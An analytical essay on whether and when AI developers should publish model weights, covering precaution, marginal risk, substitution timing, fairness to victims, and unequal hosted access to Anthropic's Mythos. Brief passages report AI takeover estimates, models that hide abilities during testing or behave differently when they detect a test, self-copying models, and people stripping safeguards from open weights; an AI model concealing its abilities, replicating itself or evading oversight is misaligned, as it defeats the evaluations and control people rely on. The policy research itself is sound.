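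The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the Wingspread statement would require a developer to prove a new technology safe only up to some agreed standard. Critics often object that nobody can prove a technology completely safe, which the encyclopedia calls a misunderstanding. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that the burden of proof affects what people try to find out. A maker that has to show its product is safe has a reason to look for dangers, but it may prefer not to look if the product counts as safe until someone shows otherwise.

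Arcuri would divide the burden of proof between the two sides. People who want a restriction would have to offer some evidence that the harm could be serious or irreversible, and the maker would have to supply information about its product. This would suit AI models, because the developer has the model and the records of its training, while outsiders may know more about how criminals or diseases work.

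The AI Frontiers essay comes fairly close to this arrangement. If necessary, it would let governments require outside evaluation before release, and make developers share the findings and document how they reached their decision. It therefore disagrees with advocates of caution mostly about models whose evaluations are inconclusive. It would let developers release those models, whereas a strong precautionary principle would have them wait.

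### Learning from use

Supporters of release argue that many effects of a technology become known only when people use it, and that reviewers may learn little from a long review of an unused model. Reviewers can look only for effects they can imagine. Stability AI foresaw that people would make sexual images with Stable Diffusion, but it would have been much harder to foresee the thousands of adapted models that depict particular people.

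In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980), who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a "dilemma of control" that applies to technologies in general. People can change a technology easily in its early days, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, it is often too deeply embedded in society to control easily. Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016) quotes him as saying that by then "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming."

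A city that has spread out around its roads, for example, cannot quickly go back to trams, even if everyone now understands the drawbacks of cars. But cities lost control over cars over decades, while the developer of an open model loses control of it on the day it publishes the weights. What the developer learns from users afterwards can improve only its later models.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recommends assessing what people know about a technology separately from how well they can control it. It lists diffuse and loosely defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage. A general-purpose language model fits that description because it has no fixed list of uses for a reviewer to check.

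Collingridge's dilemma gives some support to both sides. It suggests that a review before any use is weak and that an irreversible release is reckless. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse and correct, so that they can still act on what they learn, rather than trying to get better at prediction.

For an AI developer, this means starting with hosted access where possible. In terms of the worked example, watching real users for a while should raise the share of harmful releases that a review catches. Hosted access also reduces what the public loses by waiting, because people get some of the benefit in the meantime.

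But a hosted trial cannot teach a developer everything. People who want to retrain a model or remove its safeguards will do so more freely on their own machines, and anyone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that monitors its users. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to fill this gap by retraining the model for harmful purposes itself. A temporary hosted trial also risks becoming permanent. A company that earns money from hosted access may always find a reason to study the model for another few months, and its customers may come to depend on that access.

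### Openness and prudence in AI research

Some AI researchers tried to apply these ideas soon after OpenAI held back GPT-2. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, start from two conflicting principles in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI. One principle holds that AI research should "remain open and accessible to all". The other calls it prudent to restrict publication when misuse endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". Under this second principle, a 10 per cent chance of disaster might not justify any restriction. The Rio Declaration is much more cautious because it does not require the damage to be likely.

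Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most people who disagree about publication value both openness and prudence but hold different beliefs about the facts. They may disagree about whether misuse is a greater danger than concentrating power in a few wealthy laboratories and countries, and about whether withholding work prevents misuse or just leaves someone else to publish it. They may also disagree about whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. If so, researchers gain from practising caution early, even on models that don't need it.

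This last point is the best defence of the GPT-2 delay. The model looks fairly harmless now, but within seven years developers were publishing models that could find and exploit flaws in software.

Whittlestone and Ovadya take prudence to mean having a process for assessing risks and weighing them against benefits, with restriction as only one possible result. A developer can also vary what it releases, when, and to whom. They suggest assessing some research before it begins, as ethics boards do for studies on human subjects, because researchers can still choose a safer direction at that stage. They acknowledge that such early assessment is difficult when researchers aim to build something with very general abilities.

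Others have tried to estimate the harms and benefits directly. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping them closed with good safeguards.

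Most of the 100,000 expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and the author thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a rise about three times as large, or deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain.

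The losses would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year if each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, but still concludes that releasing the models would probably do more good than harm. This is because the author thinks open models reduce a larger danger, that future AI systems escape human control, by helping outside researchers study safety and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30 per cent.

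The conclusion depends almost entirely on that last step. The post puts expected deaths from takeover and other AI disasters at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open models would offset 100,000 deaths if they reduced that figure by only about one part in 16,000. But if they increased it by the same proportion, the harm would double, and nobody can measure effects this small.

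Several readers gave reasons to doubt that open models reduce the danger. One found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, and thought they mostly worked with smaller ones. Another pointed out that a country such as North Korea might be unable to build a leading model but could retrain a published one. A third worried that a dangerous model could hide its abilities during testing and then spread on its own once its weights were public.

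*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* does not campaign for such releases, which it describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. The post also names conditions that would change its conclusion. Open weights would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. The benefits of open weights would also shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, since that access would provide much of what the author wants from openness without the deaths.

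### Can the ethics be settled first?

Each argument for waiting assumes that people can learn something by waiting. The OECD states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. This is a serious problem for the demand that developers wait until the ethics are settled, if "settled" means that people agree.

The philosopher David Resnik distinguishes uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A year of testing may show whether a model can help someone make a virus, but it will not show how to weigh the safety of people who might catch it against the freedom of people who want to use the model without a company's permission.

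Meanwhile, longer delays lose more of the benefit of release. If each year of delay in the worked example removes another tenth of the original benefit, even a perfect review stops being worth the wait after about five and a half years, and after ten years no benefit is left. The wait for broad consensus on heritable genome editing has lasted 11 years so far, which has been bearable because relatively few people need the technique. Many more people would lose something if developers stopped publishing models for that long.

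Moral disagreements sometimes end, but requiring agreement before acting lets anyone who benefits from the status quo block change. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, yet parliaments abolished it while many people still defended it. Waiting for those defenders to agree would have prolonged the injustice.

Requiring ethical agreement before a release also has a flaw much like the one Sunstein found in strong precaution. People don't agree that publishing a powerful model is right or that withholding it is, so requiring agreement only for release favors withholding.

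A weaker condition avoids these objections. A developer should hold back the weights while serious, irreversible harm is a realistic possibility and a review could still find it in a reasonable time. Before the review starts, the developer should set a deadline and state which findings would stop the release. It should also listen to people the model is likely to affect, since they may know of dangers the testers have not considered. This consultation can end on a fixed date even if the disagreement continues.

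Under this condition, a developer could release a weak model almost at once, and the condition would matter much less if an equivalent open model were already available. If the results were still unclear on the final date, the developer could extend the review when it had good reason to expect an answer, or keep the model hosted. Disagreement about values alone would not justify further delay.

OpenAI's review of gpt-oss came fairly close to this standard because the company had said in advance what would count as failing. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai announced only an end date.

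## Whom does withholding a model delay?

A review before release protects people only if the wait keeps a model away from someone who would do harm with it. Attackers who can get a similar model elsewhere lose little, and the wait may mainly delay people who would have used the model for defence. A developer that withholds a model to delay misuse therefore needs to know who else could get the same capability, and how soon.

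### What attackers and defenders gain from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after the dispute over GPT-2, examines when publishing AI research increases misuse and when it reduces it. Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. A state with its own leading laboratory hardly needs the publication, and someone who cannot understand it gains nothing. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing a model's weights widens this zone because it also helps people who could not have afforded to train the model.

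Publication helps defenders, like attackers, only if they lack the knowledge and can use it. Defenders also need a remedy that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Software companies often have both, since they can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws depends on this. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. Landlords could read about it as easily as burglars could, but the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

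Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often exploit social habits, which, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. For example, criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of openness, so their conclusion is only part of a case for withholding.

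They were also writing when the main worry was machine-written text. Today's models can find flaws in software, which defenders can often repair. Publishing a model with that skill is easier to justify than publishing a voice-cloning model, provided defenders repair the flaws before attackers exploit them.

### A mathematical model of delay

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the question of who would get the capability anyway into mathematics. A laboratory has already built a dual-use AI model and must choose how to release it. Three groups might use it:

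- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. They might steal the weights, buy hosted access through intermediaries, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or download a foreign release.
- Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and misuse whatever is easy to get.
- Distributed defenders include the maintainers of open-source software and small organisations that protect their own systems.

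The laboratory has four options. It can control access to the model, usually by hosting it. It can give selected defenders an early copy and publish the weights later. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with almost none.

Commey assumes that if the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a chance of finding one that stays constant from one moment to the next. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year then has a probability of e^(−λt) of still lacking one after *t* years, and waits 1/λ years on average. The paper's rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

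Commey then calculates the share of the future each group spends with the capability, giving later years less weight. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year, the share is λ/(λ + 0.35), which is 73 per cent for the adversaries and 67 per cent for the defenders. The share always rises with λ, so restriction leaves sophisticated adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster.

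This result is simple, and Commey calls the paper's theorems elementary. It is useful mainly because it shows what developers assume when they say that withholding a model gives defenders more time.

### Who gains after a year

A developer may care less about the whole future than about a fixed date t, such as a year from now. Immediate release gives everyone the model, but some people would have found a substitute by then anyway, so release adds capability only for the rest. If the model is equally useful to every group, and its full usefulness counts as 1, release adds an expected e^(−λt) at that date for a group that finds substitutes at rate λ.

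| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release, after one year | Added by release, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Distributed defenders | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | About 0 | About 1 | About 1 |

Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries and narrows the gap between them. This is the best argument against assuming that delay favours defenders.

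It does not show that release is the better choice, because opportunists gain more than either group. Suppose opportunists do as much harm with each unit of capability as sophisticated adversaries do. Release then adds 1.39 units for attackers and 0.50 for defenders, so to offset the added harm, each defensive unit would have to prevent about 2.8 times the harm that an attacking unit causes. If opportunists did only a tenth as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries, that ratio would fall to about 1. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither calculation accounts for the fact that the weights cannot be taken back after release.

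Release can also help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful for attack than for defense, at 1.10 against 0.95. Defenders gain more after a year, by 0.47 to 0.43, but adversaries gain slightly more after six months. Defenders may also find substitutes faster. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that the defender is sometimes a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could make the discovery itself. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'.

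### Which release policy comes out best

Commey ranks the four policies by adding the ordinary benefits of open weights, such as privacy and competition, and subtracting the harm from misuse and a one-time loss for irreversibility. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, but they make defenders' work 13 per cent less effective, and sophisticated adversaries remove them.

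Commey then repeats the calculation for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. In the table, a score closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Score in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights at once, with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights at once, with almost no safeguards | −1.96 | 6.8% |

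The shares depend on which values someone chooses to try, so they are not probabilities. When Commey narrows the ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations. With wider ranges, it is best in 32.3 per cent, almost level with immediate release with safeguards at 33.4 per cent. People who accept all the paper's equations could still disagree about the policy if they chose different ranges.

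The scans are more informative about which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 25.3 per cent of combinations when sophisticated adversaries are at their slowest and in 12.9 per cent when they are at their fastest. The share rises from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent as opportunistic misuse goes from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, and falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of open weights increase. So even if serious attackers will get the technology anyway, as is often claimed, that may matter less than how much harm amateurs do or how much everyone else benefits from open weights.

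Giving defenders an early copy comes out well in the baseline, but the best head start there is 1.72 years. This is close to the two-year maximum that the calculation allows, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. A head start works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy and τ is the length of the head start in years, the probability of this is

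μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The paper sets μ at 2.5, an average of about five months. A year's head start then succeeds 70 per cent of the time, while two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3, succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, a long head start may achieve little. With rates of 0.5 and 4, even an unlimited one succeeds only one time in nine.

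The estimate of how much misuse safeguards deter seems too high, because an opportunist who can't remove a model's safeguards can download a copy from someone who has. Users posted such copies of gpt-oss within days of its release. If safeguards deter less misuse than assumed, open release looks worse.

The other assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently. But a rival laboratory may publish a comparable open model, which all three groups can download on the same day. If that happens after six months, release will have given everyone, including the opportunists, the model six months sooner, but it will have added nothing to anyone's capability by the end of the year. Commey acknowledges that the mathematics leaves out such shared events. How often they happen depends largely on how far open models are behind closed ones.

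### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches open models with closed ones that performed about as well and compares their release dates. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested its ability to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

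That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer of them. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

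AISI warned that its result did not predict how quickly open models would catch up with two closed ones, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made an unusually large advance in April. Later results are mixed. In a joint assessment published on 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it 6 to 7 months behind in October on its page *Open-weight models*.

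*SoK*, a November review of AI's ability to find and fix software flaws, compared scores on twelve security benchmarks and found a lag of about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10 (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). The evidence therefore no longer clearly shows that the gap in cyber skills is closing, but the tests differ too much to show that it has widened.

In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI reported that open models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Open models may do better on public questions because they have seen similar ones in training.

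The time an attacker has to wait can differ from the lag between release dates. Moonshot AI recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 specialised processors, so many people who can download it cannot run it themselves. But open models can be very cheap to use once a hosting company runs them. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with an open model from DeepSeek.

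The lag shows roughly how long a company with a leading closed model can keep that level of capability out of general circulation. A developer deciding whether to publish the best open model so far instead needs to know how soon another open model will match it. That could take years or, when several Chinese laboratories are competing closely, a few weeks.

### What defenders do with the time

Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the leading models delays the spread of their cyber skills "by months only", and advise defenders to assume that attackers have these skills. A delay of several months could still be valuable, because a company that learned of a flaw from a restricted model could often fix it before an open model caught up. In the study's sample of flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes them on to software companies, the median time from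 report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

Many flaws are not fixed that quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start, and it has reported flaws to the people who maintain the affected software. By early November 2026, they had fixed the flaws in 464 of the 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed first, but in only 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. Some of these reports were recent, so the totals should rise. Companies that searched their own code did much better, and three reported shipping many times more fixes than before. A head start seems to help most when the people who receive the model also control the software.

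Some evidence supports Commey's idea that wide access brings in new defenders. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and organisations credited with finding software flaws from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 per cent of the credits went to first-time finders. Most records do not list the tool used, so open models may have contributed little to the increase. New finders also add to the number of unrepaired flaws unless someone pays for the repairs.

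Attackers have not visibly sped up. Among flaws exploited soon after disclosure, the median time from disclosure to the US government listing them as exploited was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. This is mildly reassuring about earlier open models, but it is not evidence about GLM-5.3, because the 2026 figures cover only flaws disclosed up to mid-July, six weeks before its weights were released.

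### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open release often argue that critics blame a model for harm that people could have done without it. A fraudster who writes a convincing email with an open model might have written it just as easily with a hosted chatbot. On this view, only a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds, counts against it, so critics must show more than that someone could misuse the model. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing, in Commey's summary, that an open model's risk must be measured against its substitutes. They also traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to the same two features, which are that people can customise them and developers can barely monitor them.

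The principle is sound, and it exposes gaps in the evidence, such as the lack of a comparison group in the experiment with Llama 2 and the 1918 influenza virus. But developers have been slow to apply it. OpenAI tried to compare gpt-oss systematically with existing tools, but Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not make such comparisons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

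The marginal risk of releasing a model depends partly on what each group could use instead. A state agency that can buy access to an equally capable hosted model through a chain of false customers may gain almost nothing from the release. A teenager may gain a great deal, because the hosted model's provider will refuse the teenager's requests and can close the account. A single figure for marginal risk hides this difference. Commey recommends that reviewers estimate the risk separately for each group.

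A comparison made on the day of release can also mislead. Users may retrain the model later, and Tse and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test.

The more basic objection, which also applied to gpt-oss, is that small risks add up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that successive releases can substantially increase total risk even if the increase from each one looks acceptable. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises yearly losses from AI-assisted fraud by no more than 10 per cent above their level at the time. After eight such releases, the losses could more than double even though every model passed the test. Banks and their customers may adapt between releases and prevent this, but a test that always starts from the latest baseline would not reveal the accumulated increase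 if they didn't.

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed that researchers ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same work, and the argument that a publication adds only a little to what is already public. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory justifies publishing by pointing to the others, none will withhold anything.

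A company acting alone may find this hard to accept, since its restraint achieves little if its rivals are certain to publish. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one company's decision will change. But a government or a group of developers writing a rule for many releases also needs to estimate the total risk, preferably before it becomes unacceptable, because the rule will affect what every developer does. In the fraud example, a regulator that refuses the ninth model prevents only the harm that model would have added, since nobody can recall the first eight.

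## Who is treated unfairly by open release, and who by withholding?

An open release can do more good than harm overall and still be unfair to the people it harms. A student whose classmate makes sexual images of her with a downloaded model never agreed to the model's release, and she may have no use for it. Withholding a model can also be unfair, for example to a small security team that must protect its systems without a tool that larger companies already use. Philosophers' tests for when one person may put another at risk strongly support the student's complaint, but their results are more mixed for cyberattacks.

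### When one person may put another at risk

Risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this ignores who gets the benefits and who suffers the harm. In his example, a repairman could stop a gas leak in a chemical factory but would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, which would kill ten people on average. Sending the repairman therefore minimises expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

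Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by other people, which other considerations can sometimes override. An absolute right would rule out driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians. Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because each of us could then stop our neighbours from driving or heating their homes with coal. Likewise, no AI developer could get permission from everyone a model might affect, and companies that host closed models don't have it either. So a lack of consent is not enough to condemn a release.

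Hansson allows exposing a person to a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, she may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while using goods from another factory that pollutes someone else's air. A stricter rule, requiring her to gain more from each risk than she stands to lose, would stop most traffic, because she gains nothing from most strangers' driving. Hansson adds that the system must be "equitable", because a society could otherwise give all the dangerous jobs to one class and leave its members barely better off than they would be on their own.

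Under this test, a developer must justify exposing a particular person to a risk, which is harder than showing that a release is good on balance. Hansson calls the test preliminary, and its result depends on how broadly one defines the system. Almost everyone benefits from open software as a whole, but few targets of sexual deepfakes benefit from image models that companies publish without filters. Almost any release would pass under the broad definition, so the narrower one seems more useful.

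### Chances beforehand or outcomes afterwards

Another test comes from contractualism, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates the test with the case of killing a man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Contractualists compare individuals' objections rather than adding them together. Bob's objection to dying is stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so killing him is wrong however many people it would help.

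The test is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes an example the philosopher Johann Frick uses to address this problem. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 children would die.

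Frick judges the vaccines by each child's chances beforehand. Suppose full health is worth 10, death is worth 0 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. The second vaccine is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, compared with 8 for the first. The second vaccine is riskier, but it is in every child's interest, so no child could reasonably reject it. Other contractualists judge the vaccines by how the children end up. They would choose the first, because some child is almost certain to die after receiving the second, and that child has a stronger objection than anyone with a paralysed leg.

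This disagreement matters for open models because a release can expose a very large number of people to a small risk. Each person's objection may be slight if we judge it by their chance of harm before the release, but if we judge by outcomes, somebody has suffered serious harm that the developer could have foreseen.

Frick would reject a third vaccine that fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whom the doctors can identify, since it offers those 1,000 nothing. Rüger asks what happens if the doctors have tested the children but lost the record of which ones it will fail. Every child again seems to have a 99.9 per cent chance, so Frick has to permit the vaccine, although nothing has changed for the children who will die. In the same way, a developer could make a release easier to justify by not finding out whom it would harm. Frick can partly answer this, because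 he excuses ignorance only when learning more would take more effort or money than people can reasonably demand. He would not excuse a developer who could easily find out.

Judging outcomes afterwards has the opposite problem because it seems to forbid too much. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who does not benefit from air travel but loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. If ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, about ten of them will be injured. Losing an arm is worse than having to travel more slowly, so the test would forbid all air travel.

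Endörfer proposes compensating the victims. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, a guarantee of that sum would remove Jeb's objection to air travel. If we considered only people's chances before the accident, paying everyone under the flight paths 50 cents would be just as good, since a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents. But Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his 50 cents. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* takes a middle position, counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under.

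### A woman targeted by deepfakes

A woman whose face someone puts into sexual images is in much the same position as Jeb. A developer might reply that any one woman's risk was small beforehand and that free image tools benefit her too. But nobody has measured that risk well, and women bear almost all of it.

She could object even to a small risk if a lower one would have brought a similar benefit. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who argues that people can reasonably reject a risk in such cases. The developer could have lowered the risk by filtering the training data, as Stability AI did for version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. If the filtered model was nearly as useful, which many users disputed, she could reasonably reject the release of an unfiltered one, even on Frick's approach and even though filtering would not have ended the abuse.

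Her complaint is stronger if we judge the release after its outcomes are known. It was foreseeable that some people would use an unfiltered model to humiliate real women, and this humiliation is worse for a victim than losing a free image generator is for a user. Compensation could help in principle, but the offender is often anonymous, and no payment can remove every copy of the pictures. The release also fails Hansson's test, because women bear nearly all of this risk without getting a larger share of the benefits.

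### A hospital hit by a cyberattack

The unfairness is less clear when the victim could also have used the model. Suppose a criminal uses an open model to break into a small hospital's network, and the hospital has to cancel operations. The hospital could have used the same model to look for flaws in its own software. A large hospital with security engineers might be better off after the release. A small one without them gets the extra risk and little of the benefit, so the release would probably fail Hansson's test for that hospital. The developer could make the release fairer by helping to repair widely used hospital software before publishing the weights.

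The patients have more at stake than the hospital. Nobody can compensate a patient who dies because of the attack, so judging the release afterwards by its outcome seems to forbid it. But withholding the model could also lead to a death. In Commey's mathematical model, attackers often find a substitute before defenders do, and a patient might then die because the hospital lacked a tool the attackers had. That patient's objection to withholding would be as strong as the first patient's objection to release. Since contractualists don't add objections together, they have little basis for choosing between the two policies.

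Frick's approach gives a clearer answer here. A patient should prefer whichever policy makes a successful attack on the hospital less likely. Which policy does so depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can find substitutes, and may differ from one hospital to the next.

### What people lose when a developer withholds a model

Companies that withhold a model's weights normally still sell hosted access to customers of their choice. This gives those customers an advantage over everyone else and gives the company power over the customers. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to help, which makes withholding a model seem easier to defend than releasing it. But that reasoning better fits a company that never runs its model at all, since outsiders would then have little to complain about.

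Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that hosted access strengthens a few companies that already have the most computing power, data and money. A university in Malawi, for example, might want a medical chatbot in Chichewa, a language that few AI companies have much reason to support. If it depends on a hosted model, the company sets the price and can change or end the service. If it has the weights, it can adapt the model itself without paying to train one from scratch. Smith and colleagues see such reuse as a way for poorer countries to make up for some of their lack of computing power, though the largest models still need hardware that few universities can afford.

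Researchers also lose out when developers withhold models. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, is very critical of open developers but accepts that open models let researchers control their experiments, repeat them later and study how a model works inside. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos pointed out in a Carnegie Council podcast that people can do much of the harm with the weights alone, but many of the benefits also require the training code and details of how the developer built the model. Publishing only the weights may therefore give criminals everything they need without giving researchers enough for their work.

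Seger suggests letting outsiders retrain a hosted model through a controlled interface. This would help many researchers and businesses, but they would still need the permission of the company hosting it.

Publishing the weights does not by itself share power equally. Smith and colleagues note that large companies can profit from improvements that outsiders make to their open models. Users also inherit the developer's choices. For example, a DeepSeek model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Atkinson argues that open models have not broken up the small group of companies that dominate AI. Even if that is true, the Malawian university would still have a model that no company could take away.

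### Claude Mythos and unequal access

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in 2026 shows how unequal hosted access can be. In April, the company announced Mythos Preview and described it as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model for defence. Anthropic named 11 other launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

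Anthropic reasoned that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so defenders needed a head start. It had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the threat might well justify a large defensive effort, but called the lack of a planned public release bad news for those who were not trusted partners.

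Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company announced about 150 more places. Outsiders can benefit without using the model. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for example, the repair also protects a clinic that has no access to Mythos. But a clinic that relies on software from a small local company gains much less unless somebody with access checks that software.

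The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those waiting. European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. Anthropic then offered ENISA a place in Glasswing, which would have made it the first European body with access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. The EU had to arrange suitable security before ENISA could get access. In early June an ENISA official said the agency did not yet have active access, as Digital Watch reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Another source at the agency told Agence Europe that nobody had confirmed the arrangement, according to *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

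On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic halted access to both and said it believed officials had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). The European Commission responded that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

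Some early users kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including the American security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, observes that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. A summary of that article describes ENISA as "cut off", but the agency's statements earlier in the month suggest that it lost access it had been promised, not access it already had.

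American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 27 June, Euronews reported that Anthropic could restore access for certain US organisations (*Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). Four days later, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported that the government would lift the export controls (*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). ENISA waited until September for access, three months after selected partners had received the model, according to Euronews (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

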